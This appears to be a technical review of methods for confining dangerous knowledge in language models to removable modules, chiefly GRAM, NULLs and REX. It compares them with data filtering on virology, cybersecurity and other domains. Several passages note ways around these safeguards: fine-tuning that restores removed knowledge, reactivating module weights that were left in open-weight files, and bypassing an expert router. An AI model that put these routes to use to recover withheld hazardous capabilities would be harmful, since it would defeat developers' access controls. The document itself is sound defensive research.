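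On a core batch, the core MLP runs, and with a probability called core robustness ($p_{\text{cr}}$), one randomly chosen module runs too. Training then updates all the weights that took part.

On an auxiliary batch, the core MLP and the module for that batch's domain both run. The batch always updates the module, but it updates the core weights (everything outside the modules, including the attention layers) only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$, called the auxiliary spread.

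The auxiliary factor ($p_{\text{af}}$) sets how often the model trains on a domain's batches. With a factor of 1, the domain's share of batches matches its share of the data, and a factor of 3 triples its share of batches. The extra batches replace core batches, so training doesn't take more compute.

For their 800-million-weight model, Roland and colleagues set core robustness to 0.2 and auxiliary spread to 0.5. Four batches could then go as follows:

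| Batch | Random draw | What runs | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | No module (80% of core batches) | Core | Core |
| Web pages | Cybersecurity module (5% of core batches) | Core and cybersecurity module | Core and cybersecurity module |
| Virology papers | Core may learn (50% of virology batches) | Core and virology module | Core and virology module |
| Virology papers | Core frozen (50% of virology batches) | Core and virology module | Virology module |

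In the second row, the cybersecurity module is trained on ordinary web pages because a security firm will also use its model to write emails and summarise reports, with the module on throughout. Unless the module has run on general text in training, its output on those tasks could be unpredictable, and the core would not have been trained to work with it.

In the third row, the developer deliberately lets some virology into the core, where it will remain after ablation, because a small module may not be able to learn a subject well by itself. Shilov and colleagues ran into this problem when they let biology text change only the designated weights, and even the full model was poor at biology. Auxiliary spread lets the developer choose how much isolation to give up for a better specialist model.

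An auxiliary factor of 3 for three of the domains and 4 for Lisp code raised the four domains' share of the batches from 1% to about 3%. Virology accounted for about 0.7% of the batches. The virology module also ran on one in twenty core batches, and there were so many of these that it processed between six and seven times as much general text as virology text.

Setting the gradients of a group of weights to zero does not freeze them, because the usual optimiser, AdamW, bases each update on a running average of recent gradients and also shrinks every weight a little at each step. If a module sat idle for most of the run, its weights would slowly shrink. Roland and colleagues follow Shilov and colleagues in giving each group of weights its own optimiser, so that the program can skip the update for any group that should stay fixed.

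The rules above require a label for every batch. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, they added a rule that the core and all the modules run and update on unlabelled text. This relies on absorption to concentrate each subject in the right module. To get good results, they also had to cut the core to 95% of the baseline's MLP width and each module to 1.25%. They don't explain why, but larger modules, running together on half of all the text, might have picked up general knowledge that ablation would then remove.

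### Serving a profile

Once the model is trained, the developer serves a profile by turning on the modules it includes and ablating the rest, which takes no further training. With the switches in the order core, virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, the anonymous user gets (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the vaccine laboratory gets (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the firm that defends power stations gets (1, 0, 1, 1, 0).

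If the developer hosts the model, ablation can be a setting on the server. For an open-weight release, the developer has to delete the module's weights from the files, or anyone who downloads them could turn the module back on.

Roland and colleagues give an example from the children's stories, in which the prompt has a boy called Samuel wake before dawn to a strange whirring noise outside. With the module for alien stories on, the model continued with a small glowing alien in his yard. With that module ablated, Samuel looked out and saw tiny silver robots working in the fields. The story was still fluent, but its explanation for the noise drew on other topics. A model trained without the alien stories also produced a robot. These are single random samples, so they only illustrate the effect.

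A module can also be partly on. In the 800-million-weight model, the researchers multiplied one module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As they raised this number, performance on the module's domain rose steadily from the ablated level, reaching a compute ratio of about 0.98 for virology, while core performance stayed flat. In principle, a developer could use this to give some users partial access. But the compute ratio measures how well the model predicts virology text on average. A half-strength module might still hold the particular facts the developer wants to withhold, so someone would have to test for those directly.

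The power-station firm's profile needs two modules at once, a combination that never occurs in training when every batch has a label. The training rule doesn't ensure that two modules will work together, but Roland and colleagues found that they mostly do.

They also tested whether one model can hold many more modules by raising the number of auxiliary topics in Simple Stories from 4 to 20, while keeping those topics' combined share of training at 20%. Core performance stayed at about 0.88 and retain performance between about 0.89 and 0.91. Forget performance ranged from about 0.65 to 0.74 and rose modestly as they added topics. Each topic received less text as the number grew, so the test changed both the number of modules and the size of each domain. It also used simple stories and a small model, and 20% is a far larger share than dangerous subjects would have in a real training set.

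### What the settings trade off

Roland and colleagues varied auxiliary spread and core robustness separately on Simple Stories, in models with 26 million weights, and averaged three runs at each setting.

They first raised auxiliary spread from 0, where the core never learns from auxiliary text, to 1, where it always does. Core robustness stayed at 0.5.

| Measure | Auxiliary spread 0 | Auxiliary spread 1 |
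|---|---|---|
| Core performance | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Retain performance | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Forget performance | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Forget performance after fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.97 |

All the scores rise together, so the model improves for vetted users but also for anyone whose profile leaves the topic out. Forget performance rises by 0.20 and retain performance by 0.16, so the gap between them narrows slightly. Filtered models scored 0.78 on removed topics in the same setting. The forget score at zero spread was lower, at 0.69, but some of the difference probably comes from the model being weaker overall, since its core performance was also below filtering's 0.96.

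A gap remains even at a spread of 1, where the core trains on every auxiliary batch. This may be because the module also runs on all of those batches, so it can take over part of the learning, and the core can come to depend on the module's output. Either would lower performance once the module is removed. The last row suggests that this separation is shallow, because a short round of fine-tuning on the removed topics brought the model almost back to the baseline.

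Very low and very high core robustness affect different users. To show this, the researchers measured core performance with all the modules ablated and, separately, with one module on, keeping auxiliary spread at 0.3.

At a core robustness of 0, the modules never run on general text during training. Core performance was 0.98 with the modules removed and 0.87 with one on. The module had learned to adjust the core's output for stories on its own topic, and it made similar adjustments to other stories. A vetted user with a module turned on would therefore have had a worse general model than an anonymous user.

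At a core robustness of 1, some module runs on every core batch, so the core is never trained alone. It comes to depend on having a module active, and its performance fell to 0.79 when all modules were ablated. This time the anonymous user would have had the worse model. At core robustness values between 0.4 and 0.8, both configurations scored about 0.93.

More training on general text also leaves a module less specialised. As core robustness rose from 0 to 1, retain performance fell from 1.05 to 0.92 and forget performance fell from 0.77 to 0.71. Roland and colleagues count the lower forget performance as a slight improvement in removal, but the ablated core was getting worse at everything at the top of the range, which may account for some of the drop.

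The GRAM paper recommends an auxiliary spread of 0.3 to 0.5 and a core robustness of 0.2 to 0.5. Its dual-use experiments used values in these ranges, but it reports no similar sweep on dual-use text or at larger sizes. The best values could well differ in those settings, especially because a module for virology has much more to learn than one for alien stories.

### Keeping gradients apart in a mixed batch

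Each update of the 800-million-weight model uses 672 sequences of text, more than the processors can hold at once. Eight processors handle 12 sequences each at a time, so a full batch takes seven rounds. The usual solution is gradient accumulation, in which the program processes the batch in smaller portions, called micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then makes a single update.

This is simple if every micro-batch in an update follows the same routing decision, which Roland and colleagues call uniform accumulation. The program adds up all the gradients and then updates only the permitted groups of weights. But one update then consists entirely of virology and hundreds of others contain none, so the mixture of text is right only on average over the run.

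Heterogeneous accumulation puts different kinds of text into the same update, as ordinary training does, but the program keeps only one running total of gradients for each weight. Suppose one micro-batch contains web pages and should change only the core, even though the virology module is on, and the next contains virology papers and should change only the module. If a weight in the module gets a gradient of 0.3 from the web pages and −0.4 from the papers, the total is −0.1. That is a quarter of the gradient it should get, and the program can't recover the two parts from the sum. Core weights also get gradients from the virology papers, which shouldn't change them.

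Roland and colleagues consider the contamination of the core largely harmless, because the core is large and auxiliary spread already lets it learn from many auxiliary batches. They worry more about the modules, whose own text is so scarce that gradients from general text could swamp it. (Their account of accumulation has core text changing only core weights, whereas their main description of GRAM also updates the module that happens to be on.)

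They solve this by freezing weights separately for each micro-batch. When a module should run without changing, the program runs it on a detached copy of its weights. The copy has the same values, so the output is identical, and gradients still pass back through the module to earlier layers. But the program adds nothing to the running total for the module's own weights. In the example above, the web pages would contribute 0 and the total would be −0.4. At the end, the program updates only the groups that have received gradients.

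In models with 200 million weights, switching from uniform to heterogeneous accumulation raised GRAM's retain performance from 0.75 to 1.11 and its core performance from 0.94 to 0.99. Forget performance barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69. This is a large effect for a seemingly minor technical change, though the researchers ran each version only once.

They suspect, but have not confirmed, that gradients from core text diluted the modules' updates under uniform accumulation. This fits poorly with their definition of uniform accumulation, in which all the micro-batches in an update share one routing decision. It also doesn't explain why the ordinary baseline, which has no modules, rose from 0.76 to 1.00 on the same measure. Bunching the text together may be harmful in itself. At this size, each domain had about 10 million tokens and an update used about 220,000, so uniform accumulation would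 put all the virology text into about 45 of some 18,000 updates. GRAM gained more than the baseline, so the modules may make the problem worse. Adapters trained on a filtered base model gained much less, going from 0.83 to 0.90.

The choice of accumulation affects how to read the scaling experiments. Below 5 billion weights, every method except the baseline used uniform accumulation, and Roland and colleagues raised GRAM's auxiliary factor to 3 or 4 to make up for the lost retain performance. At 5 billion weights they switched to heterogeneous accumulation but left the factor high, and GRAM's retain performance on virology jumped to 1.51. They now think a factor of 1 would be enough with heterogeneous accumulation.

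## How closely one training run matches separately filtered models

Roland and colleagues tested how closely GRAM matches filtering by comparing profiles of a GRAM model with models trained from scratch on only the text each profile allows. They also tested branching, both with adapters and with full copies. Filtering used a complete training run for every profile, while GRAM and branching were each limited to the compute of one run for all profiles. The scores are compute ratios relative to a baseline trained on all the text.

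### Four removable story topics

The smallest comparison used Simple Stories and models with 26 million weights. The researchers made four of the 48 topics removable, choosing the first four in alphabetical order: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. They trained one filtered model on the other 44 topics, and four more on those 44 plus one removable topic each. For GRAM, they narrowed the core MLP from 2,048 neurons to 1,856, so that the core plus one 192-neuron module was as wide as the baseline's MLP. They trained every method with three random seeds.

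| Method | Core | Retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.780 |
| GRAM | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.766 |
| Branching with full copies | 0.874 | 1.029 | 0.722 |
| Branching with adapters | 0.841 | 0.928 | 0.692 |

The differences between GRAM and filtering are small enough to be variation between runs. Branching had lower forget scores than either, but probably in part because its base model had less training. If the topics are equally common, the four removable ones make up a twelfth of the stories. Each branch trained on two batches of core stories for every batch on its own topic, so the branches used about a quarter of the compute and left three quarters for the base model. A base model with less training is worse at every topic, including the core ones. This handicap is much smaller with the dual-use data, which is only 1% the size of the core data.

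The forget score of 0.77 does not by itself indicate poor removal, because filtering scores 0.78 with models that never read a story on the topic. The scores for each topic show why both are high. In this table, the "without" columns come from the profile that removes all four topics.

| Topic | Filtering, without | Filtering, with | GRAM, without | GRAM, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.637 | 0.952 | 0.612 | 0.966 |
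| Alien encounters | 0.689 | 0.989 | 0.691 | 0.988 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.844 | 0.945 | 0.851 | 0.929 |
| Bygone eras | 0.899 | 0.962 | 0.903 | 0.926 |

The stories all use simple English and similar plots, which a model can learn from the 44 core topics. Most words in an alien story have nothing to do with aliens. Stories about bygone eras apparently add very little to what a model can learn from the other topics, since a model trained without them still scored 0.90.

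Some modules also had little effect, which the average doesn't show. Turning on the module for bygone eras raised GRAM's score by only 0.02, which is about the margin of error, while the module for deadlines raised it by 0.35. The good evidence for GRAM therefore comes from deadlines and aliens, where there was a lot to remove and GRAM scored close to the filtered models both with and without the module.

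The experiment with up to 20 removable topics is weaker evidence, because Roland and colleagues report no filtered models to compare it with. They attribute the modest rise in forget scores to there being less text per topic. But the added topics may also have resembled the "bygone eras" topic more than the "deadlines" topic, in which case filtered models would have scored higher on them too.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

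The main comparison used models with 800 million weights, again with three runs per method. The 16 billion core tokens consisted of 13.4 billion from educational web pages, 2.4 billion of code in languages other than Lisp, and 160 million from general scientific papers. The four auxiliary domains had about 40 million tokens each, and all but Lisp consisted of research papers. The cybersecurity papers also covered networking and operating systems.

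The general papers were a control. Without them, a filtered model might predict virology papers badly just because it had never seen a reference list or a page of equations converted to text. The researchers prepared the general papers in the same way as the auxiliary papers, so that differences in score would reflect the subject.

However, they labelled text by its source dataset rather than its content, so a web page explaining how viruses enter cells counted as core data, and every model trained on it. There were probably many such pages. Rathi and Radford chose the same web collection, FineWeb-Edu, because it contained enough biomedical text for their unfiltered models to learn some medicine. The comparison between methods is still fair because all of them used the same core data. But filtering here means leaving out only a set of virology papers, and a filter that also searched the web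 pages would probably have removed more knowledge.

These are the averages over five profiles, the one that keeps no domain and the four that keep one each:

| Method | Core | Retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 |
| Branching with adapters | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 |

The three methods are almost equal on removal. Roland and colleagues report similar results for full copies. They also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method whose main weakness appeared only under fine-tuning.

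GRAM's higher retain score could come from differences in training, so it doesn't mean that GRAM makes better specialists than filtering does. GRAM trained on three or four times as many batches from each domain as the filtered models did. The filtered models also used uniform gradient accumulation, which lowers even an ordinary model's retain score, while the baseline did not. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM also benefits from training on all four domains, because knowledge of one may help with another, but the experiment can't separate this effect from the other two.

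GRAM's core score was slightly lower than filtering's. It was also lower at all seven model sizes in the scaling test, by 0.006 to 0.031. A likely reason is that GRAM trains on less core text. The extra auxiliary batches replace about 2% of it, and the researchers shortened GRAM's training to offset the computation the modules add.

The forget score averages 0.54 but varies widely by domain. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. If each domain's score is about the same in every profile that removes it, the five-profile average implies a score of about 0.69 for virology when its module is off. By that estimate, an anonymous user's model would predict virology papers as well as the baseline did more than two thirds of the way through its training.

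The base model used for the adapters never trained on the cybersecurity papers and still scored 0.72 on them, so GRAM is not the main cause of these high scores. A model can evidently learn much of what it needs to predict a paper on networks or cryptography from web pages, ordinary code and general papers. It learns far less from them about Lisp, whose notation differs from that of most programming languages.

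GRAM's core learned from a lot of auxiliary text, which makes it more surprising that GRAM removed so much. Virology batches were three times as frequent as in the baseline's training, and the core weights updated on half of them, so the core updated on about 1.5 times as many virology batches as the baseline did. As with the children's stories, the module may have taken over much of the learning, or the core may have come to depend on the module. Fine-tuning is a better test of such dependence than the forget score.

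These results give a developer little reason to prefer GRAM to adapters. Roland and colleagues stated in an earlier conference abstract that their method preserved capabilities better than LoRA. The final experiments used adapters with an optimised data mix, and their main comparison no longer shows that advantage.

### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes. They used about 20 core tokens per weight, a common rule for using training compute efficiently, so the core data ranged from about 1 billion tokens for the smallest model to 99 billion for the largest. The auxiliary data was always 1% of the core data. To save compute, they trained filtered models for only one profile, which keeps virology and removes the other three domains. They trained each model with up to 800 million weights three times, but trained the 2-billion and 5-billion-weight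 models only once.

| Weights | Forget: filtering | Forget: GRAM | Forget: adapters | Retain: filtering | Retain: GRAM | Retain: adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.665 | 0.704 | 0.652 | 0.902 | 0.939 | 0.900 |
| 100 million | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.565 | 0.915 | 0.953 | 0.909 |
| 200 million | 0.540 | 0.567 | 0.525 | 0.931 | 0.956 | 0.932 |
| 400 million | 0.500 | 0.517 | 0.489 | 0.885 | 0.984 | 0.949 |
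| 800 million | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.476 | 0.907 | 0.985 | 0.951 |
| 2 billion | 0.427 | 0.434 | 0.415 | 0.962 | 1.018 | 0.972 |
| 5 billion | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.410 | 1.006 | 1.506 | 1.048 |

GRAM's forget scores stay close to filtering's at every size, and the gap shrinks from 0.04 to almost nothing. The retain score of 1.506 at 5 billion weights comes from the switch to heterogeneous accumulation with the auxiliary factor still set high, so it is not a real advantage. The researchers report no run at that size with a lower factor.

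The falling forget scores don't mean that larger models know less about the removed domains, because the baselines improve with size too. Suppose, for illustration, that a baseline's loss on a domain after $s$ training steps is $A\,s^{-0.08}$, where $A$ is a constant that can differ between model sizes. Solving for the steps needed to reach a given loss turns the compute ratio into

$$\mathrm{CR} = \left(\frac{\ell_{\mathrm{BL}}}{\ell}\right)^{1/0.08} = \left(\frac{\ell_{\mathrm{BL}}}{\ell}\right)^{12.5}$$

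where $\ell_{\mathrm{BL}}$ is the baseline's final loss and $\ell$ is the filtered model's. If a small baseline finishes at 3.00 and its filtered counterpart at 3.10, the ratio is 0.66. If a large baseline finishes at 2.20 and its filtered counterpart at 2.36, the ratio is 0.42. These losses are invented, but they give roughly the ratios measured for filtering at the smallest and largest sizes.

The large filtered model has the lower ratio, but it predicts the removed domain much better than the small model that trained on that domain. The large model's loss of 2.36 corresponds to a typical probability of 9.4% for the correct token, while the small model's loss of 3.00 corresponds to only 5.0%. A low forget score therefore means that a model is much worse at predicting the removed domain than it could have been, and a developer would need a separate test to find out whether the model is safe.

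Roland and colleagues suggest why the gap widens. Most of what a small model learns from any text is general, such as grammar and common phrases, and it can learn that just as well from core data. A larger model has learned the general patterns and can then learn more of what is specific to nuclear physics, which it can't get from core data alone.

The accompanying blog post places the widening gap in virology, but the profile in this test keeps virology. The forget scores are averages over Lisp, nuclear physics and cybersecurity. At 800 million weights, GRAM's scores on those three average 0.49, the figure in the table. The scaling test therefore doesn't show whether virology becomes easier to remove as models grow.

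Rathi and Radford found a widening gap in medicine, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. Roland and colleagues' results can't rule this out. Filtering's forget score fell by 0.064 between 800 million and 2 billion weights but by only 0.008 between 2 billion and 5 billion. The two largest sizes had only one run each, which is too few to tell whether the improvement is levelling off. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model from which Moonshot removed security data, is about 600 times as large as Roland and colleagues' largest model.

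Poor tuning can also distort trends across small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable scaling trend across models with 4 million to 34 million weights when it tried 16 configurations of the training settings at each size, and needed 256 to find an accurate one. Roland and colleagues tried 12 combinations of learning rate and batch size at each of four sizes, using only baselines, and applied the resulting rule to every method. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain their whole trend, because Roland and colleagues used larger models, which are less sensitive to these settings. Each score also compares models trained with the same learning rate and batch size, so some of the error should cancel.

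The constant 1% share of auxiliary data is a more serious limitation. That share suits a narrow subject with few papers, but the filter that Jerry Wei thought necessary against biological weapons would be much broader, and O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed around 10% of their training data. If a single domain were that large, its module would have far more to learn relative to the module's size. A developer also couldn't triple the domain's share of batches without displacing a fifth of the training text. Roland and colleagues expect that the methods might then diverge from filtering and from one another.

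### Several modules at once

GRAM could save the most compute if users could combine modules freely, because four modules would then give all 16 profiles. Roland and colleagues tested this at a model size of 800 million weights by turning on all four modules and, in a separate test, all four adapters.

| Text | GRAM, virology on | GRAM, all on | Adapters, virology on | Adapters, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
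| Core | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.948 | 0.761 |
| Virology | 0.985 | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.780 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.760 | 0.949 | 0.723 | 0.790 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.650 | 0.963 | 0.601 | 0.829 |
| Lisp | 0.070 | 0.843 | 0.103 | 0.844 |

The adapters interfered badly with one another. With all four on, the model predicted cybersecurity papers only slightly better than it did without the cybersecurity adapter, and it was much worse at general text. GRAM's modules worked far better together, although they had never all been on at once in training, but turning on the other three still lowered the core score by 0.06 and the virology score by 0.04.

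The researchers don't have a clear explanation for the difference. One possibility is that each adapter learned similar corrections to the frozen base model, since half of its training text was core data. Four adapters would then make the same correction four times. GRAM's core keeps changing while the modules train, so it can make most of the general corrections itself.

These tests cover only six of the 16 profiles: no module, each module alone, and all four together. Roland and colleagues report no scores for the ten profiles with two or three modules, including the power-station firm's, though these are the profiles that free combination is meant to provide. Since four modules work together fairly well, two probably do too. The profile with all four is the least useful for access control, because an ordinary unfiltered model already provides it and scores higher.

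A developer who uses adapters can get around the interference with a short extra training run for each combination, whereas GRAM needs none.

### When half the labels are missing

In the comparisons so far, every batch had a label. Roland and colleagues also trained models with 400 million weights after removing the labels from a random half of the data. Filtering and branching used the unlabelled text as core data, because nothing marked the virology in it. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with the core and all the modules switched on. The results are averages over three runs.

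| Method | Core | Forget |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.986 | 0.851 |
| Branching with adapters | 0.986 | 0.854 |
| GRAM | 0.957 | 0.600 |

Filtering and branching score almost the same because, with the adapters off, both leave a model trained on the core data plus the unlabelled half of each domain. That half was enough to bring the model most of the way to the baseline. GRAM trained on the same text but kept much less of that knowledge in its core, probably because of absorption.

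This is GRAM's clearest advantage over adapters, but it comes from an extreme case. Filtering removed slightly more than GRAM when the labels were complete, but far less when half of them were missing. The two methods must perform equally somewhere in between, but Roland and colleagues didn't look for that point. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the relevant text in their labelled test documents. If a developer's classifier did as well on real training data, GRAM's advantage might be small.

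The missing labels were random, as in the Spanish experiment, so the test didn't cover a classifier that consistently misses particular kinds of text. It also didn't cover false alarms, in which a classifier labels ordinary medicine as virology and so sends it to a module that most users won't have. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as a subject for future research.

The researchers measured only the profile with every module removed. They don't report whether the much smaller modules they used in this test still make a good model for a virologist.

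### From predicting papers to dangerous skills

All of these comparisons measure loss, or how well a model predicts the next token, and Anthropic acknowledges that none of them tests performance on real tasks. Loss is often a good guide to ability. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size or design, but this evidence applies only to models trained on the same data, and filtering changes the data.

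Two models can reach the same loss in different ways. Suppose a filtered model scores 0.5 on virology, meaning it predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did halfway through training. The filtered model has finished learning general English but has read no virology papers, while the half-trained baseline had read half of them and was still improving at general English. The two could easily answer a question about viral proteins differently.

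Roland and colleagues give a few examples of where the loss rises. In a sentence about the herpes virus HSV-1, ablating the virology module made the model worse at predicting words such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly affected its predictions of ordinary words. They chose the sentences to illustrate the effect, so the pattern may not be general. If it is, a forget score of 0.5 would understate how much specialist knowledge the model lacks, because so many words in a paper are ordinary. But a model could do badly on specialist vocabulary overall and still know the few facts that matter most for making a weapon.

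Even among ordinary models, loss doesn't reliably predict particular skills. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), a study of models trained on chemical data, found that larger models and more data lowered the loss but didn't consistently improve performance on chemistry tasks, which varied widely.

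The best evidence that these losses reflect real ability is that Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored around chance on medical exams. Rathi and Radford could make this comparison only with their largest models, which have 1.8 billion weights, because the smaller ones did too badly even without filtering. GRAM's 800-million-weight models were probably also too small. Its 5-billion-weight models should be large enough, but Roland and colleagues report no exam results for them.

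An exam would still leave out much of what makes a model dangerous. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, but an attacker needs working exploits. Moonshot's results suggest that a model can learn much of the skill of writing them from general training in code. Virology papers describe experiments that worked, but someone trying to grow a virus would mostly need help with failed experiments.

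## Removable weights for single sources and removable experts

GRAM gives each broad domain its own module and requires training the whole model from scratch. Two other designs from 2026 confine knowledge differently. Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models (NULLs) give each of millions of sources, such as single articles, its own small set of weights. REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts) starts from a pretrained model and moves its dangerous knowledge into parts that the developer can delete.

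### A hundred neurons for every article

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) considers a developer who must remove one source after training, for example because a newspaper objects to the use of an article. The ideal result is the model the developer would have obtained by training without that article.

NULLs changes only the MLP blocks. In the main experiment, each block has 500 shared neurons, called the backbone, and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. Every article runs through the attention layers and the whole backbone, but only 100 of the sinks. The article's title seeds a random number generator that picks those 100, called the article's mask, so the same article always activates the same sinks.

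Each layer has 8,000 sinks for about six million articles, so articles have to share them. Each sink serves about 75,000 articles, but two articles have on average only 1.25 sinks per layer in common. An article's combination of sinks is therefore practically unique, and the model doesn't have to grow with the number of sources, as it would if each source had its own module.

Training is otherwise ordinary, and each text updates the backbone as well as the text's active sinks. The researchers think an article's facts still end up in its sinks because training on other articles interferes with what the backbone learns. Suppose only one article gives the birthplace of a minor painter. The backbone learns a little of this, then trains on millions of other articles, whose updates partly overwrite it. Each of the sinks for the painter's article is active for only one in 80 other articles, so the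 sinks retain more. When the model next trains on the painter's article, the sinks leave less error for the backbone to correct, as in absorption. But when many articles mention a fact, each one reinforces it in the backbone.

The same researchers had earlier tried gradient masking in *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025). Repeated stories updated only designated neurons, and all other stories updated only the rest. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one. Removing the designated neurons then made it worse at the other stories too, because the remaining neurons had adapted to their presence. GRAM's auxiliary spread guards against the slow learning, and its many core-only batches guard against the damage from removal, so these results are stronger evidence against the original form of gradient routing than against GRAM.

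### Removing a Wikipedia article

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on Wikipedia, making seven passes for a total of about 32 billion tokens. They then had GPT-5 turn factual sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions with plausible wrong answers. Their measure of knowledge is the truth ratio:

$$\mathrm{TR}=\frac{P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}P(w_j\mid q)^{1/|w_j|}}$$

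Here $a$ is the correct answer to question $q$, $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the wrong answers, and the exponents adjust for differences in answer length, measured in tokens. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.2 per token and the wrong ones average 0.05, the ratio is 4. The researchers count a fact as known if the ratio is above 1.

To remove an article, they ran the model with the sinks of the most similar other article instead. For 200 sampled facts that appear in several articles, the truth ratios hardly changed. For another 200 sampled facts that each appear in only one article, most fell to nearly zero. Some stayed high, but a model retrained without the articles could predict those facts too, presumably from related text. The average truth ratios closely matched the retrained model's, both for the facts it could predict and for those it couldn't. By contrast, two post-hoc unlearning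 methods damaged knowledge from similar articles about as fast as knowledge from the target article.

The design didn't noticeably harm general ability. Across four benchmarks of science questions and everyday reasoning, the NULLs model averaged 0.560 and a standard model with the same number of weights averaged 0.555, each with an uncertainty of 0.013. One of the four is a two-option test on which the models scored 0.530 and 0.510, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it could hardly have shown a loss.

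Swapping the sinks leaves the article's own sinks in the model. The swap may be enough if the model stays on a developer's server, but anyone who has the weights, the article's title and the rule for generating masks could turn those sinks back on. Ghosal and colleagues suggest setting the sinks' weights to zero for permanent removal, but their experiments test only the swap. Other articles also use those sinks, so one deletion would remove about one of another article's 100 sinks per layer, and 55 deletions would remove about half of the pool.

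### Millions of sources or a few domains

A second experiment comes closer to removing a whole subject. The researchers sorted web text into 5,000 clusters by topic, added the seven Harry Potter books as one more source, and trained a model with 1 billion weights on 3.8 billion tokens. With the books' sinks swapped out, the model continued the first book's opening words about the Dursleys with text about a city council's business. It also did no better at predicting the books or answering questions about them than a model trained on the web text alone.

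They also tried to recover the knowledge by searching for prompts that would make the model reproduce passages, and by fine-tuning it on part of the books and measuring its loss on the rest. In both tests, the model behaved like the one that had never trained on the books. Fine-tuning undid a post-hoc unlearning method within 10 steps.

Roland and colleagues see two main differences between NULLs and GRAM. First, GRAM limits how much the shared weights learn from removable text, and NULLs doesn't. Second, they tested GRAM on a few broad domains at several model sizes, whereas the NULLs experiments isolate many individual facts at one size.

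In GRAM's terms, NULLs has an auxiliary spread of 1. The Harry Potter result is surprising because, at that setting, fine-tuning undid nearly all of GRAM's removal of story topics. The results may differ because each removable story topic made up about a fiftieth of the training text, while seven novels are a far smaller part of 3.8 billion tokens, so other text would have overwritten more of what the backbone learned from them. If that is the reason, NULLs might work less well for a large domain.

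NULLs is also designed to keep whatever several sources have in common. Removing one virology paper would leave most of its content in the model, because other papers contain the same facts. A developer could treat all virology papers as one source, but would have to decide this before training, and virology on ordinary web pages would still reach the backbone. To act as a specialist, the model compares the prompt with each source and activates the sinks of the closest one. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle prompts that draw on several sources and how to post-train such a model without blurring the separation.

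### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

A mixture-of-experts model already has removable parts, its experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained one whose experts came to specialize by topic without labels. They suggested, but did not test, switching off its biomedical experts as an alternative to filtering. In a standard mixture-of-experts model, knowledge is more scattered across the experts. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, point out that post-hoc unlearning often just teaches the router to avoid the experts that hold the dangerous knowledge. An attacker who bypasses the router can still reach it.

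REX deletes experts outright. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tested it on Qwen3.5 (35 billion weights), Gemma 4 (26 billion) and Intern-S2, whose size they don't give. Each layer of these models has 128 or 256 experts, and the router picks eight per token. The researchers worked on biosecurity and cybersecurity separately, using the text collections that accompany the WMDP benchmark as dangerous text and educational web pages as general text. The method has six steps:

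1. In each layer, they count how often the router picks each expert on dangerous text and on general text, and copy the eight experts with the largest difference. The copies are called target experts. They also scale the eight originals down by a factor of 0.3 to 0.7, so that these compete less with their copies.
2. They train the experts and the router on both kinds of text. Dangerous text can change only the target experts. General text runs with the target experts blocked and can change only the original experts, whose dangerous knowledge gradually fades.
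3. During this training, two extra penalties teach the router to separate the subjects. One applies if the target experts get less than 65% or 75% of the routing weight on dangerous text (depending on the model), or more than 2% on general text. The other applies if a target expert comes close to being among the eight picked for a general token.
4. They cut out the target experts and clean up the remaining model with RMU, a post-hoc unlearning method. It changes experts in three early layers so that dangerous text produces misdirected internal activity.
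5. They put the target experts back and fine-tune the entire model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data.
6. They cut the target experts out again to make the public model. Authorised users get the version that still has them.

REX needs the third step because, unlike GRAM, it keeps a learned router, which has to detect dangerous text without a label. The training worked better for biology, where the target experts' share of the routing weight on dangerous text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. For cybersecurity, the share reached only 35–47%.

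"Relocation" is a loose description. In four of the six combinations of model and domain, the researchers set the target experts' learning rate to zero in the second step, so those experts learned nothing new at that stage. They kept a copy of the originals' knowledge while the originals lost some of it.

### Scores before and after instruction tuning

The table gives accuracy on WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25%. "Full" models have the target experts, "public" models don't, and "tuning" is the fifth step.

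| Model and domain | Original | Full, before tuning | Public, before tuning | Full, after tuning | Public, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 80.8% | 32.4% | 81.7% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 61.9% | 29.6% | 78.6% | 55.0% |
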